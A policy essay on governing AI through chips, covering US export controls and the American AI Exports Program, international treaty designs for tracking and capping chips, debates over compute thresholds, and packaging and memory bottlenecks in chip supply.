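Senator Banks's GAIN AI Act of 2025 would have required sellers to offer advanced chips to customers in the United States before sending them to China, and to export only those the customers did not want. This would have protected an American company looking for the same chip. It would have done less for one waiting for a Blackwell, which might turn down an H200 even if making it had used up scarce factory capacity. The January rule's condition on factory capacity addresses this gap, but it relies on the seller's certification instead of an offer to buyers.

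Nvidia replied in September 2025 that it had enough H100s and H200s to fill every order without delay, and that it never deprived American customers to serve others. Two months later, Huang said that "cloud GPUs are sold out". Both statements can be true, because cloud companies can have rented out every chip they own while Nvidia still has new ones to sell. But full data centres suggest that customers would soon want more.

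Congress dropped the measure from the 2025 defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. Banks later said the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. Huang had called the bill "detrimental" to the United States, though he has also said American companies should get the best chips first. When Banks confronted him about this at a hearing in December 2026, Huang said he did not recall the remark or know the details of the bill, Eastland reported.

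The clearest evidence of scarcity is Nvidia's own account of the remote-access rule. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, said it would have no effect on revenue because of the backlog of orders, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If she is right, other buyers are waiting for the chips that Chinese customers would have used, which supports the scarcity objection and weakens the claim that Nvidia needs these sales to fund research.

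### The American AI Exports Program

The case for selling widely is stronger outside China, where the United States has less reason to fear how buyers will use the chips and governments are freer to choose between American and Chinese suppliers. The American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered in July 2025, is meant to win those customers by promoting complete packages of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. A buyer of a whole package has more to replace if it later switches suppliers.

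Groups of companies apply to the Commerce Department. An American company must lead each group, and Chinese companies and technology are excluded, as Mondaq's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals For American AI Exports Program* (2026) explains. The department presumes that a package meets its American-content test if at least 51% of the hardware's value comes from manufacturing in the United States. That threshold could be hard to meet for packages built around chips from Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Successful groups get faster review of export licences, priority for federal financing and help from American diplomats.

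The department received 78 applications and chose 33 consortia, led by 19 companies, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. The department also renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, for "Super Intelligence". The chosen consortia receive government support but not a contract. The department was due to open a second route on 30 November 2026 for groups formed around a particular foreign deal. These groups need to supply only the parts that the deal requires.

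Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against using the programme to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. The selection criteria partly address this by favouring markets where American support could determine whether buyers choose an American or a Chinese supplier. The number of consortia is weak evidence of whether that works. A better measure would be the number of contracts that Huawei could have won but that went to an American group because of the financing or the faster licence.

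### What evidence would show dependence

Customers depend on a chip supplier if switching would be slow or expensive even when another supplier has chips available. Large sales alone would not show this, because a company can buy Nvidia's chips this year and Huawei's the next if its software runs well on both.

Chinese demand for Nvidia hardware is strong. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's weaker RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which the export rules allow. Those orders cast some doubt on Huang's claim that Chinese buyers will not accept lesser chips. But a general shortage of computing power would produce the same prices and orders, so neither shows that buyers are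 tied to Nvidia's software.

Better evidence would come from Chinese developers who can get both Nvidia and Huawei chips. If those with more H200s delayed adapting their models to Huawei's chips, or ordered fewer of them than similar companies without H200s, that would suggest American sales are slowing the switch to Huawei. If they trained on H200s but kept moving inference to Huawei, as Beijing wants, that would suggest the sales have done little to keep them dependent on American chips. Researchers could also compare countries outside China where Nvidia and Huawei both offer chips, and count how many customers change supplier when their first systems wear out.

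## The case for counting and capping chips by international agreement

Export controls and export promotion both aim to keep the United States ahead of China. Supporters of an international agreement worry more about what any country, including the United States, might build. They fear that much more capable AI systems could escape human control or help people make weapons, and that no country will slow down alone. They therefore want governments to agree on limits to AI development and to enforce them by tracking chips. Some of their proposals would restrict only the largest training runs, while the strictest could also limit how many chips the world makes each year.

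### Why chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms

AI developers need compute, data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that compute is the easiest of these to govern because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is concentrated. They rate compute high on all four properties and rate no other input high on any of them.

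Compute is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of chips, in buildings that use a lot of power, whereas an algorithm can be stored unnoticed on a laptop. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of the largest class, above 100 megawatts, existed in 2023.

Computing power is excludable, meaning that its owner can keep other people from using it. Whoever holds a chip can cut its power or network connection. Two people also cannot use the same computing capacity at once. By contrast, anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, and nobody can recall them after publication. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

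Inspectors can also measure compute by counting chips and looking up their speed, but they have no comparable way to measure talent. Finally, because few companies make advanced chips, inspectors can count the chips at a handful of factories before they are shipped around the world.

All this helps much more with controlling how models are trained than with controlling how they are used. A single copy of a trained model can run on a few chips, and if its developer publishes the parameters, anyone can download them. The proposals below therefore concentrate on preventing anyone from training dangerous models.

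### The comparison with uranium

Most of these proposals borrow from nuclear arms control. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects their nuclear facilities. Inspectors pay close attention to enrichment, the slow and expensive process that turns uranium into reactor fuel or, if it continues long enough, into weapons material. Training an AI model is also slow and expensive, needs special equipment, and can lead to harmless or dangerous results. The chip corresponds to the centrifuge that enriches the uranium.

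Chips are in one respect easier to control than nuclear goods, because some steps in chip production have only one manufacturer, while each of the goods that nuclear exporters jointly restrict has between 6 and 59.

In other respects, chips are harder to control than uranium. They give off no radiation, so customs officers cannot find them with a detector. Uranium's enrichment level is also a good indication of its intended use, while a highly capable model has many possible uses. The biggest difference is that a stolen weapon design is of little use without the nuclear material, but a stolen model lets the thief skip training. Sastry and colleagues conclude that limits on chips need to be combined with strong computer security. They also point out that the nuclear rules developed over decades, mostly in response to crises.

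### What the designs would limit, and who would check

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way for inspectors to tell whether someone has used a large number of chips for a forbidden training run. Each chip's firmware, its built-in control software, would occasionally save a snapshot of the model parameters held in the chip's memory, and the developer would keep records of each training run. An inspector could later retrieve a snapshot and ask the developer to prove which run produced it. If the developer could not, the inspector would have reason to suspect a hidden run. The scheme is meant to keep the developer's model, data and settings confidential.

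*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and colleagues, sets out six layers of checks, so that an agreement doesn't have to depend on any single one. Some use the chip itself, for example to certify what work it has done. Others monitor it from outside, with network taps and sensors that help estimate how much computing is going on. Inspectors could also rerun part of a declared job to see whether they get the same result. The remaining layers rely on people, including whistleblowers.

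*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes using access to chips as the incentive for countries to join, since checks alone give them no reason to. Each country would regulate its own developers, and an International AI Agency would monitor whether it did so properly. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. Chipmakers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer to a registry, which auditors would check at random. Belfield thinks reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start the registry.

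*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving governments a "Compute Pause Button", the ability to halt all training above a set amount of compute. Chip factories would declare what they make and where it goes, and cloud companies would verify the identity and plans of their large customers. An international body would keep the registry and coordinate inspections. National authorities would do most of the enforcement, through fines, export bans or cutting off essential supplies.

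The strictest and most detailed design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers think that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of 15 articles. The United States and China would be the first members of the treaty's Executive Council, each with a veto, and a technical body would run the system day to day.

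The treaty sets limits by the amount of training compute:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, apart from exceptions that the technical body authorises, for example in medicine.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must submit its code and data in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission.
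- Nobody may add more than 10²³ FLOP of training to a model that already exists.

The treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would stop new training well short of the frontier, since between 50 and 100 models had already passed it by mid-2025. Companies could keep running their existing models. The treaty would also ban research into better training methods, because developers could otherwise use them to build stronger models within the limit.

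### Chips already sold

Any agreement would have to deal with the roughly 42 million H100e already sold, and the designs differ sharply in how they would do it.

Belfield proposes tracking advanced chips from the factory to their destruction, but he relies mainly on chips becoming obsolete. He argues that companies must keep buying new generations to compete, so a country cannot evade the agreement for long by stockpiling. The need for new chips would put pressure on a country that wants to stay at the frontier for years, but it would do less to stop one that already owns enough chips for a single dangerous training run.

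Al Ramiah and colleagues propose updating the firmware of installed chips so that they stop or slow down after a set number of operations unless an authority renews their licence. They think this could be ready within a year, but a well-funded owner could probably tamper with it. Adding secure hardware to old chips would be more reliable but would take several years of research. Chips sold before tracking began could also escape Shavit's scheme unless someone found and updated them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes network taps and sensors that operators could install around old chips without changing the chips, but inspectors would still need to know where the chips were.

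That is why Scher and colleagues would have governments find the chips. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100e would have to keep it in a declared facility open to inspectors. They chose 16 because so few chips would take a very long time to break the training limit. At 8-bit precision and half of peak speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second:

10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds, or about two years

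Larger clusters would reach the limit much sooner, and the proposed schedule for bringing them under monitoring reflects this.

| Cluster size (H100e) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Under monitoring by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The treaty text gives governments 120 days to locate every covered cluster and move it into a declared facility, while this schedule allows two years for the smallest clusters.

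Large data centres could stay where they are, with added monitoring. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100e would generally have to move their chips to a shared site, but could keep using them over a network. Governments could buy the chips, or offer cheap electricity to owners who cooperate. They could also buy broken chips at a lower price because, under the treaty, a broken chip counts as a working one until officials certify its destruction. Each government would update its register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any of the chips.

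Scher and colleagues argue that old chips can't be ignored even if new ones soon far outnumber them, because what matters is the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. A hundred thousand hidden H100s can train the same model whether the rest of the world has 10 million chips or 100 million.

### Chips still to be made

Under the MIRI treaty, inspectors would follow new chips from the manufacture of the memory and processor, through packaging and testing, to installation in a declared data centre. A factory that they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell chips to each other but not to non-members. Even between members, sales of chip-making machines would need the Executive Council's consent, because a factory can make chips for many years, while a chip is useful for only a few.

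The council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year, at a level that allowed for replacing old chips and for some growth. The purpose is to stop a country from building up spare capacity and then leaving the treaty. Setting the cap would require a good estimate of how long chips last. To keep the stock steady, factories would have to replace a quarter of it each year if chips lasted four years, or an eighth if they lasted eight.

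The Al Ramiah proposal also includes production quotas. The chip-producing countries would agree on national shares, and each government would license its own manufacturers. Factories would log every batch of wafers, and auditors would compare the logs with output and shipping records. Individual buyers would have ceilings too. The proposal cites as precedents the US government's annual quotas for manufacturing controlled drugs and the production targets of the oil exporters' group OPEC. The drug quotas are the more encouraging comparison, since one government sets and enforces them. OPEC has no such authority over its members, who have often pumped more than they agreed to.

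Belfield proposes an agreement on which countries may import advanced chips, with no cap on world production. He argues that only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would need to participate actively. That makes the agreement much easier to start than a treaty with China. But it would not cover Huawei's separate manufacturing chain, so its influence over China would weaken as that chain grew. A cap that included Chinese production would require inspectors in Chinese factories.

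Taiwan poses a diplomatic problem for any chip treaty, because it makes most of the world's advanced chips but China does not accept it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it says it follows the treaty's principles, and it accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

### The political setting in 2026

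In late 2025, Scher and colleagues acknowledged that the political will for their treaty did not exist. Slowing AI development has since gained prominent supporters. A letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for outside evaluators in AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he agreed that the pace needed managing, according to the news agency ANI.

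Axios reported that on 25 September, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. The next exchange is due by November. These steps towards communication fall well short of limits on chips. According to the Associated Press, four days later six American technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, and Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

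The MIRI researchers also describe a gradual route to their treaty, which starts with joint declarations and early efforts to track chips. The two governments would then set up secure communication channels and confidentially tell each other the locations and sizes of their main data centres every year. They would negotiate limits only after that. The incident channel fits an early stage of this plan.

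### Objections and replies

Critics doubt that inspectors could find secret stocks of chips. Scher and colleagues themselves estimate that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by late 2025. They expect sites with 100,000 chips to be easy to find and sites with 10,000 fairly easy, but are unsure about sites with 1,000. On the table's assumptions, a hidden site with 1,000 H100s would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. That is 30 times the treaty limit and more than the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Belfield gives for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

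The designers reply that a secret project has to hide more than its chips. Inspectors could compare sales records with declared stocks, look for unexplained power use and interview the technicians who build data centres. Members could also demand inspections of suspicious sites, and any of the project's staff might report it. Together, these methods would probably expose a secret effort on the scale of today's largest data centres, but they are much less reliable against a patient government with a few thousand chips.

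A country might also comply for some years and then leave. The MIRI treaty requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing country must give up or disable its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment. The country might refuse. The MIRI researchers acknowledge that North Korea left the NPT and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Their last resort is for other members to disrupt the country's AI projects, which would be easier with its chips gathered in known places. It is hard to see how anyone could safely do that to the United States or China. The researchers mention switches that would let each of these two countries shut down the other's chips, but they did not include them in the draft.

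Destroying the existing chips and factories would give much better protection, since a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues decided against it because people would lose the AI services they already use. Keeping the chips means that a country leaving the treaty could start a forbidden training run quickly.

Others object that such an agreement would give a few governments too much power. Under the MIRI treaty, the United States and China could each block a change that the rest of the world wanted, and governments would monitor AI researchers as well as chips. Critics could say of Belfield's agreement, as they often say of the NPT, that it divides countries into those allowed a powerful technology and those denied it. The MIRI researchers answer that, without a treaty, control of superintelligence might fall to between one and ten people. This argument will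 persuade only readers who think superintelligence is realistic. Sastry and colleagues recommend more ordinary protections for any such system, including limits on what regulators can ask for, review by courts, and a reassessment of the thresholds at least once a year.

Ordinary computer users would notice little at first. Shavit's proposal does not cover consumer devices, and Belfield estimates that only about one in 400,000 chips is a most advanced AI chip. The MIRI treaty sets its limit at sixteen H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, far more than a hobbyist would spend. The treaty would affect university departments and small companies, since three standard eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the limit. Everyone would also give up whatever benefits more capable models might have brought.

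The exemption for small users depends on the ban on research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, governments would have to lower the 16-chip limit at the same rate to keep the same control over what people could train, and after three years the limit would be less than one H100.

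## The case that control of chips will matter less

Export controls, export promotion and chip treaties all assume that whoever controls the chips has a large say in who can build powerful AI. Sceptics think this is becoming less true. Developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability. Anyone who obtains a trained model's parameters can run it without the chips that trained it, or use its answers to train a smaller model. A model can also do better on a hard problem by computing for longer when it is used, and counts of training compute don't include this. Developers may learn to spread one training run over many small sites. If the sceptics are right, a government could control chip supply fairly well and still have little idea who has dangerous AI.

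Sceptics have aimed most of this criticism at compute thresholds, which attach legal duties to models trained with more than a set number of operations.

### Thresholds in European and American law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test and secure the model, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents. California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP. At half of peak 8-bit speed, 25,000 H100s would reach the European threshold in under five days and the American ones in about 47. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) puts the cost of the compute at about $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million for 10²⁶.

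The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) adds a test of company size. Most duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, roughly meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Smaller developers whose training runs exceed 10²⁶ FLOP have lighter duties, such as reporting a critical safety incident within 15 days.

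The first version of New York's RAISE Act, from December 2025, also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of at least $5 million, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Distillation trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". An amendment that the governor signed in March 2026 replaced the law's definitions with California's and dropped the rule on distilled models, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and doesn't cover companies that only use or host other developers' models.

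Laws differ in which training compute they count. California and New York count the original run plus any later fine-tuning (further training on selected data) and reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good answers). An explanatory recital in the EU act also mentions the generation of synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large first run. Many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total, so leaving it out was reasonable for the models of 2024. But if a developer used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, counting only pre-training would miss half of the total.

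### Why a fixed number covers too much and too little

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will have passed 10²⁶. The number added each year also grows in this forecast, so regulators would have more and more models to review. Cheaper compute also lets smaller companies train such models. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a $70 million training run would cost $7 million after seven years.

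Better algorithms also let developers train strong models with less compute than the regulatory threshold. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, if a model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, a model with the same abilities would take 10²⁵ in about two years. Raising the threshold would shorten regulators' list of models but miss more of these strong ones, and lowering it would do the reverse.

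California's bill says that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The EU has more room to adapt. It can classify a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as high-impact on the basis of benchmarks and other indicators, as Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out. The AI Act also allows changes to the threshold, but Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the act sets no formula for making them.

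### Hooker's critique and the reply

The best-known critic of compute thresholds is Sara Hooker, who led the research arm of the AI company Cohere. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for any fixed threshold to work. She points out that no government had explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at a given scale.

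Much of her evidence concerns small models that beat large ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. On one public leaderboard, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. These comparisons show that parameter count is a bad guide to ability. They only partly show the same for compute, because a small model trained on a lot of text can use as much compute as a large one trained on less.

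Her points about measurement are harder to answer. Some models consist of many specialised parts, only a few of which work on any one input, and the rules didn't say whether to count the training of all of them. They also didn't say how to treat a product that passes a question through several models in turn. The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological data. A developer could have avoided it by keeping that data just under half of the total. At least one biological model had already exceeded the threshold sixfold without seeming unusually dangerous.

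Hooker would replace the fixed compute threshold with one that moves each year to cover the same top share of new models, and would combine compute with other measures in a risk index. A moving threshold would keep the regulators' list of models short, but it would also release models from scrutiny as the frontier advanced, even if they were still just as dangerous. This approach makes sense if the main worry is unknown new abilities, but much less sense if the worry is a known ability, such as helping to make a pathogen.

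Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. Compute correlates with how well a model predicts its training data, which correlates with what it can do, which correlates with the harm it could cause, and all three correlations are loose. They defend the threshold only as a first filter that identifies which models need testing for dangerous abilities. Those tests then determine which precautions the developer must take. Compute suits the first step because a developer can calculate it before training starts and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model, neither of which is possible with the tests. The EU already uses user numbers this way for online platforms, which face extra duties once they have 45 million monthly users.

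This reply works well for the European and American laws, which mostly require testing, planning and disclosure. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer does some unnecessary paperwork. The reply works less well for the MIRI treaty, which makes training above 10²⁴ FLOP illegal. Hooker's objections matter much more there because the threshold largely determines whether a model can be trained.

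Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that thresholds encourage developers to use less compute, which speeds up the trend that undermines the thresholds. The effect is probably small, since a developer facing a $70 million bill already has a good reason to economise.

### Inference and distributed training

Extra computing at inference is a serious problem for thresholds. A model can write long chains of reasoning, or produce many answers and pick the best. Hooker cites an estimate that these techniques can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that they could let a model below a threshold match models above it. The gains can level off, and a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times its usual inference compute might get little benefit from most of it. But the essay also cites results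 from the ARC Prize, a reasoning-puzzle contest, in which performance had not levelled off after a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

Regulators can't easily add inference to the count, because the total would then depend on how each customer uses the model. The essay considers a second, lower threshold alongside 10²⁶ FLOP, but that would cover many more models.

The same trend makes control of chip supply more effective. An operator that uses 10,000 times as much compute on each answer gets one answer from the chips that used to produce 10,000. A country short of chips could still produce a few answers this way, which might be enough to design one weapon, but it could not give that quality of help to every soldier, hacker or engineer.

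Distributed training splits one run among several sites that exchange updates over a network. This makes large runs harder to detect, but the developer still needs at least as many chips, because the number of operations doesn't fall and slow connections may leave chips idle. The 2023 executive order required reports on clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s at peak 8-bit speed. Two linked sites with 40,000 H100s each would both have been below that threshold. Under the MIRI treaty's limit of 16 chips, someone would need more than 1,500 separate clusters to assemble 25,000 H100s, which looks impractical now but would become less so as the methods improve.

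Ansari lists distributed training among the main threats to compute governance. When the cloud provider cooperates, software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. The accuracy falls if the customer divides the work among providers. A customer turned away by one company can also rent smaller amounts from several. The November 2026 export rule counts linked sites together, but officials still have to find out that the sites are linked.

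### Efficiency widens access and raises the frontier

Better algorithms weaken chip controls as well as thresholds, because they make every chip more useful to whoever has it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) combines better algorithms and cheaper hardware into one measure, the performance a developer gets for a given spending on compute. In the paper's model, hardware determines how many operations a developer gets per dollar, and algorithms determine how much performance each operation yields. Both improve over time.

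Greater efficiency has two effects: more developers can afford any given capability (the access effect), and each developer can build something better with the same budget (the performance effect). A hypothetical example shows both at once. Three developers spend $100 million, $10 million and $1 million on each model, a certain capability needs 500 units of effective compute, and efficiency improves tenfold at each stage.

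| Stage | Units per $1 million | $100 million developer | $10 million developer | $1 million developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The richest developer reaches 500 units at stage 1, the middle one at stage 2 and the poorest at stage 3. At stage 3 all three have the capability, but the richest still has 100 times as much effective compute as the poorest and has presumably found new capabilities by then.

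The lead can shrink if performance stops being useful beyond some point. If performance above 10,000 units added no benefit, the middle developer would catch up at stage 3. The lead can also grow, because the largest developers have raised their spending fastest and increasingly keep their best algorithms secret. OpenAI described GPT-2's design in detail in 2019 but published almost nothing comparable about GPT-4.

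The same reasoning gives a rough value for an export control. If a rival has a tenth of the leader's compute, both hold their compute steady, and both gain threefold from algorithms each year, the rival reaches each capability late by:

log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years

The value of a two-year delay depends on the danger. In a contest between two armed forces or two cyber agencies, staying two years ahead may be the whole aim. If the fear is that someone will use AI to make a pathogen, the control only postpones the problem. Pilz and colleagues want governments to use the delay to prepare defences, but they warn that attackers may have the advantage in biology. Specialised models add to the problem because they can need far less computing power. The protein-structure model AlphaFold took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a hundred-thousandth of the European threshold.

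### Copying and distillation

Chip controls can't delay access to a model once its parameters are published. When Meta released the parameters of Llama 2 in July 2023, people who could never have paid for the training run could download the result. Export rules can't stop them from running a single copy. Running millions of copies still takes a large stock of chips, though, so controls keep some value against a state that wants to use the model throughout its economy or armed forces.

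Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's answers, gives the student's developer much of the teacher's ability for far less compute. Someone must still have trained the teacher, so distillation helps developers catch up more than it helps them take the lead. If the teacher is a closed model, the student's developer has to collect its answers through an account, which the teacher's owner can monitor or close. If the teacher can be downloaded, the developer can run it without an account, and the owner loses that control.

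### What sceptics would govern instead

One alternative is to regulate the whole company. Its duties could then cover inference, distillation and models used only inside the firm, regardless of how much compute any single run uses. California's revenue test is a step in this direction, but most of the law's duties apply only if the model also passes the compute threshold (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A revenue test can also miss some developers, such as a well-funded start-up with nothing to sell yet.

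Governments can also regulate how AI is used. The EU AI Act already has rules for AI in areas such as hiring and education that apply regardless of training compute, and Heim and Koessler agree that most AI rules should not depend on compute at all. Rules on use work for employers and schools, which regulators can inspect and fine, but they do little against a criminal running a downloaded model.

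That leaves rules on release, such as requiring tests for dangerous abilities before a developer publishes a model's parameters. Such rules matter most where copying is the main worry, because a developer cannot take back a published model. Offering the model only through a controlled service would let the developer block misuse, provided nobody steals the parameters.

All of these rules would still depend on information about hardware use. Regulators in the EU, and in the United States under the 2023 order, relied on the compute figures that developers reported, and Ansari found no independent technical system for checking them. Cloud companies' billing records already show how many chips a customer used and for how long, so they could help expose undeclared training runs or developers.

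Using the chips themselves to check how models are used and released would be harder than using them to limit large training runs. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study a proposed security processor that would sit beside each AI chip and enforce agreed rules. They expect small amounts of unregistered compute to remain outside any such system, but think it could still govern the most powerful models. Someone would have to tamper with many chips to break a limit on large training runs, but only a few to fine-tune or use a model in forbidden ways, and a single compromised device might be enough to steal a model.

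## What limits the making of new chips

Every policy on chips depends partly on how fast chipmakers can raise output. Epoch AI estimates that new computing power has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. There are some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between product generations, because Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

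### More chips and better chips

Total computing power rises when designers sell more chips and when each chip is faster. In 2023, Nvidia did both. According to Epoch AI's estimates, it sold about 174,000 AI chips in the last quarter of 2022, averaging 0.44 H100e each. A year later it sold about 466,000, averaging 0.96 H100e, because the H100 had almost replaced the A100:

2.68 (more chips) × 2.18 (better chips) ≈ 5.8

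The average chip improves that much only when a new generation replaces an old one, so growth was likely to slow once most chips were H100s.

Recent growth in the computing power of Google's TPUs has come mostly from shipping more chips. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter, and their combined computing power doubled, by Epoch AI's estimate. The average TPU was therefore only about 21% more powerful. A single quarter may not be typical, but shipping more chips strains suppliers more than making each chip more powerful, because every extra chip needs its own silicon, memory and packaging.

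The table shows how the supply of those inputs grew in 2025. The totals come from the figures in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components. The last column gives Epoch AI's estimate of the share that went to Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon.

| Input | 2024 | 2025 | Growth | Four designers' share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge wafers (3 and 5 nanometre) | 2.5 million | 3.8 million | 1.5-fold | About 12% |
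| Advanced packaging (wafers) | 0.31 million | 0.65 million | 2.1-fold | Over 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory (sales) | $18 billion | $35 billion | 1.9-fold | Over 90% |

Wafers are the silicon discs on which factories make chips, and leading AI chips use the 3- and 5-nanometre processes. New computing power grew 2.7-fold in 2025, faster than any of these inputs. Better chip designs and a larger share of wafers going to AI chips accounted for the difference.

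### Packaging was the first bottleneck

Nearly all advanced AI chips go through a TSMC packaging process called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). It links the processor and memory through a thin layer of silicon wiring, which holds far more connections than ordinary packaging. In late 2024 and early 2025, the four designers used almost all of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, which limited output more than anything else did.

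TSMC then expanded quickly. It could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later. Industry reports project 90,000 to 110,000 for the end of 2026. Based on the midpoints of these ranges, capacity grew 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025, but would grow only 1.4-fold in 2026.

People disagree about whether packaging was still a bottleneck in 2026. The analyst newsletter techsoda (2026), in *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, argues that the shortage eased in the first half of the year and that certification now matters more than capacity. But TSMC's managers said in July that packaging was still short, according to the summary in StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. They also welcomed competitors in packaging, because more packaging elsewhere would help TSMC sell more wafers. TSMC would be unlikely to say that if its own packaging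 lines were idle, so the shortage had probably eased but not ended.

Packages are also getting bigger. TSMC's largest current packages cover five times the area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and the company is developing packages that cover nine and fourteen times that area. A bigger package takes up more of a wafer, so the number of finished chips will grow more slowly than the number of wafers packaged.

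### Memory became the tighter limit in 2025

As packaging capacity grew, HBM became harder to get. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (May 2026) reported that all three HBM makers were effectively sold out and that the shortage was expected to last through 2027.

Demand for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has grown partly because each new chip carries more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200. HBM made up 52% of the cost of AI chip components in early 2024 and 63% in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. The four designers' total spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about two-thirds of the increase.

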